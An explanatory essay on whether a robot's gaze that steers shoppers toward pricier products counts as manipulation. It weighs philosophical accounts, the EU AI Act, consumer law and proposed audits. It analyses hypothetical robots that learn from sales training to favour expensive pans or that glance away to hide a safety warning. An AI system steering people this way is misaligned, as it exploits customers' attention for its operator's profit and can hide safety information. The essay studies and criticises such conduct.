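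All three robots move in plain view, but the intent behind their movements could still be hidden. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between the content of an influence and the intent behind it. A picture that flashes for a millisecond during a film hides both. A tobacco company that pays influencers to include its products in their posts shows the content but hides the intent. Bělohrad argues that hidden intent is what makes an influence manipulative.

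The cup robot hides nothing important, since anyone who wonders why it is looking at the cup will guess that it is about to hand the cup over. The glance at the pan is more like the paid cigarettes, because customers see it but have no reason to suspect that profit determined where the robot looked. The robot that avoids looking at the label is even harder to catch, because people rarely ask why a robot isn't looking at something.

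It's less obvious that following a gaze is a weakness. People tend to look at things that matter, so following their eyes is usually sensible. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, makes a similar point about nudges, which are subtle influences that leave people free to choose otherwise. Many nudges rely on mental shortcuts that are good rules to reason with, so a person can be nudged and still reason well. But a designer can then count on people to guide themselves toward the designer's ends. On this view, customers aren't foolish to follow the robot's glance, but the shop is taking advantage of a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

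Klenk's main objection is that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose two customers see the same glance, and one has noticed that the robot does this to everyone. On this account, the shop manipulated only the customer who hadn't noticed. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do. The account also suggests that people who miss a trick are partly to blame, and it could lead governments to educate shoppers rather than regulate shops. Counting attempts as manipulation would avoid these problems, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this.

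Klenk also argues that manipulation can happen in the open. In one example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision.

A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that an influence people know about is coercion if they can't resist it and ordinary temptation if they can. The robot's glance fits neither description well. A customer who knows about it may still not be able to stop the first shift of attention, but a pull that lasts a fraction of a second is hardly coercion. The choice that follows takes several seconds and remains under the customer's control. So the shift of attention and the choice should be judged separately.

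### Indifference to a person's reasons

Klenk's own account doesn't require anything to be hidden. Someone acts manipulatively if:

1. they use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and
2. they don't care whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this careless influence but prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan very carefully. The later account is also based on an influence's function rather than anyone's intentions. This matters if the shop trained its robot to increase sales and the robot learned to favour expensive pans. Perhaps nobody intended this, but the glance still has the function of selling pans, and whether it shows customers a reason to buy one doesn't explain why it occurs. Klenk applies the same reasoning to YouTube's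 video recommendations, whose function is to keep people watching.

The cup robot's gaze shows the person where the cup will be, which is their reason for reaching there. If the designers chose it for that purpose, it isn't manipulative. The glance at the expensive pan is manipulative, because the shop would have chosen that glance even if the pan were worse. But if the robot looked at a pan because it was the only one that worked on the customer's stove, and said so, the same movement wouldn't be manipulative. A shop that has its robot look away from the label is worse than indifferent to the customer's reasons, because the method works only if the customer misses a reason not to buy.

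This account may classify too much as manipulation. Suppose an engineer trains the cup robot only to make handovers faster, and it learns to look at the cup. Its gaze is just as helpful as before, but the robot now looks at the cup because doing so speeds up handovers, so the gaze might count as manipulative. Klenk could answer that the gaze speeds up handovers only because it shows people where to reach. Klenk also accepts that manipulation is sometimes permissible, as it often is when parents influence young children, and says it remains a challenge to avoid classifying AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

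### Attention to the wrong thing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes several other accounts. The philosopher Robert Noggle's is the easiest to apply to gaze. He thinks manipulators try to make people's mental states fall short of certain ideals, which are that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice.

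The cup robot does nothing wrong, because someone about to receive a cup should be paying attention to it. The robot that distracts a customer from a safety warning is clearly manipulative, since the customer should notice the warning when deciding whether to buy the pan. The glance at the expensive pan is harder to judge. Both pans are relevant to the decision, so a brief extra look at one is at most a small fault, and it could help a customer who had overlooked the better pan.

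Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whose standard applies. If the influencer's own standard applies, a shop that sincerely believes the expensive pan is best for everyone isn't manipulating anyone. If the standard is objective, whether the shop is manipulating people depends on how good the pan is.

Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. These accounts don't cover a robot's glance, because a customer loses nothing by ignoring it, but they might cover a robot that stares at customers until they choose something.

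### The three-part definition of a subliminal technique

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, wrote a definition to help designers, prompted by a ban on such techniques in a draft of the EU's AI Act. A glance that the customer can see isn't subliminal in the narrow sense, but Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broader one, in which a technique aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of at least one of these:

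1. the attempt to influence them
2. how the influence works
3. its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs

All three robots could qualify. Even the person taking the cup probably doesn't know how the robot's gaze makes them reach sooner. But Bermúdez and colleagues don't think that every subliminal technique is wrong. They suggest that designers ask a series of questions:

1. Does the system influence people's decisions in predictable ways?
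2. Are people likely to be unaware of the influence in any of the three ways?
3. Does the technique significantly reduce people's ability to form their own values and beliefs, or to act on them? Bermúdez and colleagues call this distortion.
4. If so, how likely is it to harm them or anyone else?

If a subliminal technique isn't distorting, they recommend monitoring the system anyway, in case that changes.

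The cup robot passes the third question. The robot that looks away from the label probably fails it, because a customer who misses the warning could breathe in fumes. Whether the glance at the pan passes depends on what counts as a significant reduction. The glance would probably change the choices of at most about four in 100 undecided customers, all of whom have time to compare the pans, so the effect on any one customer hardly seems significant. But because the question is about a person's abilities, a robot could easily pass it while weakly influencing thousands of people.

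Huawei funded this work, and one of the paper's stated aims is a definition that doesn't burden companies excessively. The definition is probably broader than a company would want. But the company using a technique would judge whether it is distorting, and has an interest in saying no.

Bermúdez and colleagues also say researchers still need ways to measure the three kinds of unawareness. Interviewing customers as they left the shop would be a start, but those who noticed the glance might not think to mention it, as in Mutlu and colleagues' guessing game.

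The table compares how the accounts apply to the three robots.

| Account | Cup | Expensive pan | Warning label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative if it works and the customer doesn't catch on | Manipulative if it works and the customer doesn't catch on |
| Indifference to reasons | Not manipulative if it is meant to show where to reach | Manipulative | Manipulative |
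| Faulty attention | Not manipulative | Depends on the pan and whose standard applies | Manipulative |
| Subliminal technique | Subliminal but not distorting | Subliminal, but perhaps not distorting | Subliminal and probably distorting |

The accounts differ on the pan because the shop's motive is bad but the effect on each customer is small. The glance is easier to condemn under an account that focuses on how the shop chose it than under one that focuses on its effect on the customer.

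### Every gaze directs attention

It may seem unfair to object to a robot's gaze for shifting attention if every gaze can do so. A robot with a head has to point it somewhere, and a robot that picks up pans has to look at them. Human shop assistants glance at things too, and nobody asks them to get permission first.

Some defenders of nudges argue in the same way. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients may be more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Even a surgeon who mentions both has to mention one first. These defenders conclude that because some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately can't be manipulative.

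The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on the way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for doing this on purpose.

A related defence is that nudges only replace existing influences with others of the same kind. The shop could say that its robot's glance replaces a human assistant's. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if this defence shows typical nudges to be harmless, it also shows the same of a certain intervention in someone's brain chemistry that seems clearly wrong. Anyone who thinks that intervention is wrong therefore has a reason to doubt the defence.

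The shop also has an option that the surgeon lacks. Its robot has to look at things, but it can avoid favouring the expensive pan by looking at both pans for the same length of time and choosing at random which to look at first.

Whether steering by gaze is manipulation depends on the rule that decides where the robot looks. The robot might look at what it is about to pick up, what it is talking about, or what the customer asked for. Customers could guess any of these rules, and each rule helps them follow what the robot is doing or saying. A rule that favours whatever earns the shop most is not easy to guess and does not help the customer.

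The comparison with human assistants also weakens the shop's case. Glances are worth following partly because they often reveal what a person is thinking. A robot that glances at the expensive pan for profit imitates that sign without the honest interest that would normally explain it. The same objection would apply to a human assistant who faked a glance to earn commission.

### Nudging people for their own good

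Steering may be easier to defend when it benefits the person. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car used subliminal vibrations in the seat and seat belt to inform drivers about their energy use. Drivers seemed to drive more economically, including those who said they hadn't noticed the vibrations. In its briefings on the AI Act, the European Commission gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver on the road for longer than is safe. Both techniques are subliminal even in the narrow sense, but only the first benefits the driver.

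A robot at home could likewise glance at a pill box when a dose is due, or at the fruit instead of the biscuits. Cohen discusses two conditions from the ethicist Naomi Jacobs that separate persuasive technology from manipulation. The influence must fit the person's goals, and the person must be aware of the intent to influence them. An app for people who want to quit smoking can meet both conditions, even if it uses peer pressure or emotional appeals. The glance at the pill box also meets both if the owner asked for reminders, but the glance at the fruit meets neither if the manufacturer secretly decided that an owner who is happy with their diet should eat less sugar.

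Critics of nudging object that somebody else is deciding what is good for the person. Klenk adds that designers may care about a person's reasons but still choose a nudge because it works, not because it reveals those reasons. On Klenk's account, that makes even a well-meant nudge manipulative. The glance at the pill box at least reminds the owner of a reason they already accept, while the glance at the fruit doesn't explain why they should prefer it. However, some philosophers think a nudge can be manipulative and still be justified.

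For robots, there is also a practical objection. A robot that can talk could say that the pills are due, which is clearer than a glance and probably more effective. A company could also change the purpose of the glances with a software update. An owner used to following the robot's eyes to the fruit might not notice when it began to favour one brand.

### What an owner could agree to

Consent might make some of this acceptable, provided that people know what they are agreeing to. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate three kinds of facts about a nudge. In the shop, they would be:

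1. The robot looks at the expensive pan.
2. This may influence what customers choose.
3. The shop arranged it for that reason.

A customer who sees the glance learns only the first. To give informed consent, they would need to know all three.

The owner of a home robot could agree to general rules about its gaze, such as letting it look at objects it is about to hand over or glance at the pill box. A company could also sell the robot for less to people who let it look more often at sponsors' products. Asking for consent before each glance would be impractical, since the question would take longer than the glance and draw more attention to the product.

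Even an informed owner couldn't know which of their choices the robot had changed, so they would be agreeing to a small chance of being influenced, much as a patient agrees to the risk of a side effect. For that consent to be reasonable, the owner should be able to change their mind and turn the glances off.

The robot also shouldn't use its gaze to get the owner's consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A robot that glances at the "Agree" button while explaining the terms would defeat the purpose of asking.

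Whether consent prevents manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation has to be hidden, an owner who understands and remembers the sponsored glances isn't manipulated by them. On Klenk's account, the glances are still manipulative because the sponsor doesn't care whether they reveal any reasons, but the owner's consent might make them permissible.

### What disclosure can do

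Disclosure may not stop the first shift of attention, since people in counter-predictive experiments followed a gaze they knew was misleading. Bermúdez and colleagues make the broader point that people who know about a nudge may still be influenced by it.

People can also resist an influence without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas imagine a chief executive who wants employees to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria put them at eye level without telling the employees. Jacob, an employee who has avoided unhealthy food for years, looks for something healthier and buys that. They argue that Jacob easily resisted the nudge without knowing about it. A customer who came in for the cheapest pan could resist the robot's glance just as easily.

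Disclosing what the shop's robot is doing may therefore help customers mainly by letting them stop treating the glance as advice, or shop elsewhere, rather than by helping them resist the pull on their attention. Journalists and regulators could also hold the shop to account.

This depends on what the shop discloses and to whom. De Marco and Douglas distinguish between being willing to reveal a nudge, revealing it, making it easy to discover, and people being aware of it. A shop could publish its policy on its website without any customer in the aisle knowing about it. A sign beside the robot would be better, but customers would learn almost nothing from "Our robot uses natural eye movements." They would learn what the robot does, why the shop wants it to, and how it affects them from "Our robot looks more at products that earn us more, because people tend to look where it looks."

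### Visitors and passers-by

In a shop, the robot's owner does the steering, so the owner's consent doesn't protect customers, who would have to agree for themselves. Walking past a sign isn't clear agreement, and someone passing by might see the robot's glance before they see the sign.

At home, a robot's owners can agree to let its gaze steer their attention, but they can't agree for their guests. If the owner got a cheaper robot in exchange for sponsored glances, a guest would see the glances without getting the discount. The guest also wouldn't know which settings the owner had chosen.

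A robot shouldn't need consent for every glance, such as a look at the cup it is handing a guest. Consent matters when the gaze has a purpose that people couldn't easily guess or wouldn't share. Since the robot can't easily get that consent from everyone who sees it, the simplest solution is to turn off sponsored glances and nudges whenever a guest is present. Using face recognition to detect guests would create a privacy problem. The owner could instead press a button when guests arrive, but this only works if the owner remembers to do it.

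### Infants and older adults

The evidence on attention doesn't clearly show that children and older people are the easiest to steer. Infants follow a robot's gaze in some studies but not in others, such as the one by Okumura and colleagues.

A study with a human face shows how weak infants' response to gaze can be. In *New evidence for learning-based accounts of gaze following* (Silverstein, Westermann and colleagues), sixteen 12-month-olds saw a woman's face on a screen with four identical objects, one each to the left, right, above and below. Her eyes then turned toward one of the objects while her head stayed still. When she looked left or right, infants spent 33% of their object-looking time on the object she was looking at. When she looked up or down, they spent 17%. Chance was 25%.

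Average looking times in Silverstein and colleagues' study suggest that infants barely followed gaze at all, although the researchers conclude that infants follow it better from side to side than up and down. Of the time infants spent looking at objects, they spent 34% to 36% on the one on the right, whichever way the face was looking. They may simply have preferred to look left and right. The researchers point out that infants respond best when the head and eyes turn together, so a robot that turns its head might have a stronger effect.

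The study also tested the theory that infants learn to follow gaze because it leads them to interesting things. If that is right, a child who grows up with a robot might learn to follow its gaze as well, and experiments with unfamiliar robots might underestimate the effect. A young child can't consent to this, so a parent would have to decide.

Older adults' attention follows gaze less than younger adults' does. *How Does Aging Affect Social Attention?* combined 82 measurements from 919 people, with average ages of about 21 in the younger groups and 72 in the older ones. The table gives gaze-cueing effects as a fraction of the standard deviation of response times.

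| Gaze | Younger adults | Older adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-predictive | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Predictive | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The effect of a non-predictive gaze, which best reflects involuntary shifts, was a little over half as large in older adults as in younger adults. A predictive gaze had a much larger effect on younger adults, probably because they deliberately used it to find the target, but older adults seemed to benefit little from the gaze being predictive. The figures for predictive gaze come from only eight measurements in each age group, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

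A robot's glance might therefore pull an older customer's attention less. But if older adults make less use of a helpful gaze, they might also be slower to learn that a gaze is misleading, though these experiments didn't test that. An older person who depends on a care robot might also trust its glances as advice, even if those glances barely shift their attention.

Cohen criticises the idea that only some groups are vulnerable to manipulation, because AI systems are getting better at finding individuals' weaknesses. This seems right for the shop robot, since an undecided 30-year-old in a hurry could be easier to steer than an 80-year-old who already knows which pan to buy.

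## What European law and other rules cover

If the cookware shop is in the European Union, the law that comes closest to banning its robot's glance is the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including harmful manipulation, which Article 5(1)(a) covers. A company that breaks this ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

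The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive body, published a draft in February 2025 and enacted the guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

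For the ban to apply, four things must all be true:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
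4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A robot that uses AI to choose where to look meets the first condition, and the ban applies to both its maker and the shop. A motorised head that moves on a timer probably isn't an AI system, even if it shifts attention just as well.

### Whether a visible glance counts

The Act doesn't define "subliminal". *Recital 29*, a paragraph of its preamble, describes subliminal components as sounds, images and videos that people cannot perceive. Under this narrow meaning, the robot's glance isn't subliminal, because the customer can see the head turn.

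The European Commission interprets the word more broadly in its February draft, nearly as Bermúdez and colleagues do. People can perceive a technique without knowing how it works or affects their decisions, so a glance in plain view could qualify. It would be enough for customers to see the robot look at the expensive pan without realising that this affected their choice.

Most of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are still things people can't consciously perceive, such as brief flashes and faint sounds. One exception is "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing "to prevent noticing other content". Magicians do this with their eyes, and so does the robot that looks away from the warning label. The definition fits the robot's glance at the expensive pan less well, because the shop wants customers to notice that pan but doesn't need them to overlook the cheap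 one.

A court might prefer the narrow meaning. The European Commission says that the bans in Article 5 should be read narrowly, because they carry the highest fines and concern the practices that interfere most with other people's freedom. The broad definition of "subliminal" is hard to reconcile with that approach, since few people know exactly how any advertisement affects them, and the definition could therefore cover most advertising. If the court accepted it, keeping ordinary advertising legal would depend mainly on the conditions on distortion and harm.

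The glance might also be a "purposefully manipulative" technique, which doesn't have to be hidden. The Commission uses this term for techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias. Recital 29 includes techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. The gaze in the counter-predictive experiments fit that description for a few hundred milliseconds, because the students knew it was misleading and their attention still followed it. But the ban concerns decisions, and a customer who can't stop the first shift of attention can still decide not to buy the pan.

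The Commission says that the ban also covers manipulative techniques that a system learns without anyone intending it to. For example, if the shop trains its robot to increase sales, the robot may learn to favour expensive pans with its glances. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the system's maker has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. The shop would struggle to call the learned glance incidental, since training would have reinforced it for increasing sales.

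A deceptive technique involves false or misleading information. A glance can change how people understand a statement, as it did for some people in Staudte and Crocker's experiment, even though the glance itself states nothing. The Commission points out that, under consumer law, the Court of Justice has already accepted that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

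### Why the glance would probably be legal under the AI Act

The shop's best defence is that the glance has too little effect. The European Commission interprets material distortion as a substantial impact on behaviour, not a minor influence. The experiments on looking and choice suggest that the glance would change the decisions of at most about four in 100 undecided customers. Changing those decisions would meet only part of the condition. The glance must also have appreciably impaired the customers' ability to make an informed decision, but they could see both pans, read both prices and listen to a fair description.

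The one good argument against the shop is that its customers don't understand how the robot may affect their behaviour. The Commission says people making an informed decision should understand this about an AI system. But the customers are missing only one fact about the robot, which is far from the "substantially reduced ability" to decide that the Commission has in mind.

The Commission borrows a test from consumer law, based on how a practice is likely to affect an average person in the group it targets. Consumer law assumes that this person is reasonably well informed and observant, though the Court of Justice has accepted that biases may impair their decisions. The test is not statistical, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a certain percentage of customers changed their minds, and the shop couldn't win just by showing that 96 of 100 customers were unaffected.

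If manipulation is highly personalised, a regulator can instead look at its effect on a particular individual. This would matter if, for example, the robot had learned that one regular customer, when in a hurry, buys whatever the robot looks at.

The ban also covers systems whose objective is to materially distort behaviour, even if they haven't yet done so. An instruction to "draw attention to the premium range" would be weak evidence of such an objective, because shop displays do the same. An instruction to "keep customers from reading the label" would be much stronger evidence.

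Harm is an even bigger obstacle. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission suggests weighing its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people affected are. As a made-up example, suppose the expensive pan costs €40 more and a chain of shops has 100,000 undecided customers a year. If the glance leads four in 100 of them to buy the expensive pan, together they spend an extra €160,000 a year. But each spends only €40 more, and gets a pan that may well be better.

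The Commission counts the number of people affected as a factor, but it expects the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". Small losses spread over many customers are therefore unlikely to meet that standard. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a home robot that steered one owner's purchases every day for years might fall under the ban more easily than a shop robot that steered thousands of people once each.

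### Cases that could be illegal

The robot that looks away from the warning label is the most likely of the examples to break the ban. It uses misdirection, and a customer who misses a safety warning can't make an informed decision about the pan. The case would depend on how dangerous the fumes are. The European Commission regards temporary discomfort as too minor, but a serious effect on someone's health would be enough. A regulator would also need to show a plausible link between the robot's gaze and the harm, and the shop could argue that the customer might have missed the label anyway.

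More expensive products could also make a difference. A robot in a bank might look at whichever of two loans is more profitable for the bank, and choosing the wrong loan can cost a customer thousands of euros. But people usually take longer to choose a loan than a pan, and they have paperwork to read, so it would be harder to show that the robot's glance had changed their decision.

Article 5(1)(b) of the Act separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. However, the system does not have to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is an assistive robot that forces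 older people to do things against their will, seriously damaging their mental health. Another is a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Such a toy could use its gaze to draw a child's attention to a shelf to climb.

This second ban wouldn't necessarily apply every time an older person follows a robot's gaze, because the system has to exploit something about the person's age. Gaze shifts the attention of adults of all ages, and it affects older adults less than younger ones. The Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence when a technique works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities.

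Steering that helps people is mostly outside both bans. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It may cause them some discomfort, but the benefits to their health outweigh this. The Commission's other example is a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language, which it doesn't consider manipulative if the system is transparent and people freely consent. A robot could therefore look at the pill box when its owner has asked for reminders. It could probably also legally look at the fruit without asking, since eating an apple is unlikely to cause significant harm, though the owner might reasonably call this manipulation.

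### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The bans target AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*), so they don't cover a robot's gaze.

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Among other things, it requires makers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. This does little for the customer in the shop, who can already see that the robot is a robot but needs to know why it looks at the expensive pan.

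### Consumer law

Consumer law suits the shop robot better than the AI Act does. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices, and others that fall short of the care expected of a trader and are likely to distort consumers' decisions. It applies to a motorised head on a timer as much as to a robot with AI. It doesn't require significant harm, so an extra €40 could be enough.

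A regulator has to prove only that the glance was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it sold any pans. But the directive defines distortion in nearly the same words as the AI Act, including the appreciable impairment of a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The shop could therefore use the same defence, that a brief glance at one of two visible pans doesn't impair anyone's judgment. It could add that everyone expects shops to promote their more profitable goods.

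The shop would be in a weaker position if it had advertised the robot as an impartial adviser, because a profit-driven gaze would make the advertisement misleading, whatever the robot said about the pans. The shop's position would also be weaker if the maker of the expensive pan had secretly paid for the glances. The directive treats hiding the commercial purpose of a practice as a misleading omission if the purpose isn't obvious and the omission is likely to affect what people buy. Customers know that the shop wants to sell them a pan, but they have no reason to suspect that a manufacturer has paid for the robot's glances.

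On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive but keep its substance, and would apply both online and offline. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on it. If they adopt it, its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already has a similar ban. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, whereas Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law.

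A shop robot isn't an online platform, so Article 25 doesn't apply to it. Article 10 would apply to a cookware shop's website, including an animated face that glanced at expensive pans. It's less clear whether Article 10 would apply to a robot standing beside the shelf. The software that controls the robot may run on a remote server, but most people wouldn't call a turning head an online interface. If courts agreed, the rules would be stricter for a glance on the website than for the same glance in the shop.

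That gap could widen, because the proposal would make it easier to ban new deceptive designs online than offline. It includes a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the digital part of the list without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should be able to update the whole list, including the part that covers offline practices. For example, if steering by robot gaze became common in shops, the Commission could quickly blacklist its on-screen equivalent but would need new legislation to blacklist the robots' version.

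Two other parts of the proposal could matter for robots. Sibony and colleagues note that it would recognise that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only their age or a disability. This could help, for example, a grieving customer whom a fixed list of vulnerable groups would leave out. The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a relevant decision. A company that used its home robot's eye contact to keep people talking could then be distorting a decision, even if they bought nothing.

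### Data protection and product safety

EU data protection law places few limits on a robot that gives every customer the same glance, because the robot doesn't need to know anything about them. But if the robot uses a camera to track where identifiable customers look, that information is personal data. Companies must process it lawfully, fairly and transparently, and collect no more than they need. If they rely on consent, customers must give it freely and know what they are agreeing to.

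These rules apply mainly to the more personalised kinds of steering. A robot might learn which glances work on a particular customer, or wait until the customer is looking at an expensive pan before offering to wrap it. The European Commission gives a similar example of manipulation: a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A robot that used eye movements instead of emotions to time its offers would raise much the same objection.

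The duty to limit data could also affect how engineers build the robot. To time a glance, the robot only has to detect whether the customer is looking at its face. The eye-contact detector that Lombardi and colleagues built for iCub reports only this, so a shop robot with such a detector could delete each camera image immediately. A shop that kept recordings of where every customer looked would have to explain why it needed them.

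Product safety law could apply to some robots that the AI Act's bans don't reach. As the Commission notes, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and it covers risks to both mental and physical health. The harm doesn't have to be significant in the AI Act's sense. If a home robot often looked at a hot stove and a toddler tended to follow its gaze, the manufacturer might have to fix the robot's behavior even though nobody was being manipulated.

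### A gaze rule that people can check

The European Commission encourages companies that use potentially manipulative techniques to be open about how their systems work, to give people control and to follow good industry practice. For a robot, the first step would be to write down the rule for where it looks. The rule should be short enough to fit on a sign, for example: "The robot looks at what it is talking about or about to pick up. When it compares products, it looks at each for the same length of time, in random order."

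A rule that covered only a robot's first glance would be easy to get around, because total viewing time and the last look had more influence on people's choices in the pooled experiments. A shop could have its robot look at the cheap pan first and then linger on the expensive one. The rule therefore also has to cover how long the robot looks and where it looks last.

The shop also shouldn't use sales figures to train the software that controls the gaze. Otherwise, the robot could learn to favour expensive pans in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as turning its head more sharply toward them. Customers should be able to turn off any glances that aren't needed for handing things over or avoiding collisions. A simple request such as "please stop looking at the pans" should be enough.

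### Logs of where the robot looks

A published rule is of little use unless someone can check whether the robot follows it. The robot could log when each look happened, its target, how long it lasted, the reason for it and the software version. If the controller takes its target from a sentence, as the one by Hu and colleagues does, the log could include that sentence. The log wouldn't need to include anything about the customer, so the shop could keep it for a long time with little risk to privacy.

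An auditor can find much smaller biases in the robot's logs than by watching it for an afternoon. If the robot chooses at random which of two pans to look at last, there is about a 95% chance that the expensive one will come last in 47% to 53% of 1,000 conversations. If the robot's probability of looking at the expensive pan last is actually 55%, the result will fall outside that range about nine times out of ten.

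The log records where the software aimed the head, which may not be where customers thought the robot was looking. People usually misjudged the robot's gaze in the follow-up to Mutlu and colleagues' guessing game. A company could also falsify its logs. An auditor should therefore compare some entries with video of the robot, and ask a few people to stand where customers do and say which pan it seems to be looking at.

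### Tests with randomised gaze

A shop can tell from a robot's logs that its gaze is biased, but not whether the bias changes what people buy. To find out, the shop has to vary the gaze at random and compare sales. If the robot already looks at products in random order, the shop can check whether customers more often buy the product the robot looked at last. To measure the effect of longer looks, the shop would have to make the robot look longer at a product chosen at random each time.

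Test results would be useful evidence in a legal dispute. The European Commission says regulators should judge a system's likely effects from existing scientific knowledge and information about its impact in real life. There is hardly any such information on how robot gaze affects shopping. If a large test found almost no effect, a regulator would have trouble arguing that a robot's glance distorted customers' behaviour.

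The drawback is that the shop would also learn from this test how much money it could make from a biased gaze. An independent auditor should therefore see the results, and the shop should commit in advance to what it will do if the effect is large. It could agree to keep the robot's head still whenever customers are comparing products.

Testing whether gaze hides information would be easier. Some customers would talk to a robot that looked away from a notice on the pan, and others to one that kept its head still. An interviewer would ask them what the notice said. If 60% of those who met the still robot could answer, but only 45% of the others, about 175 customers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The notice could contain washing instructions instead of a safety warning, so that missing it would put nobody in danger.
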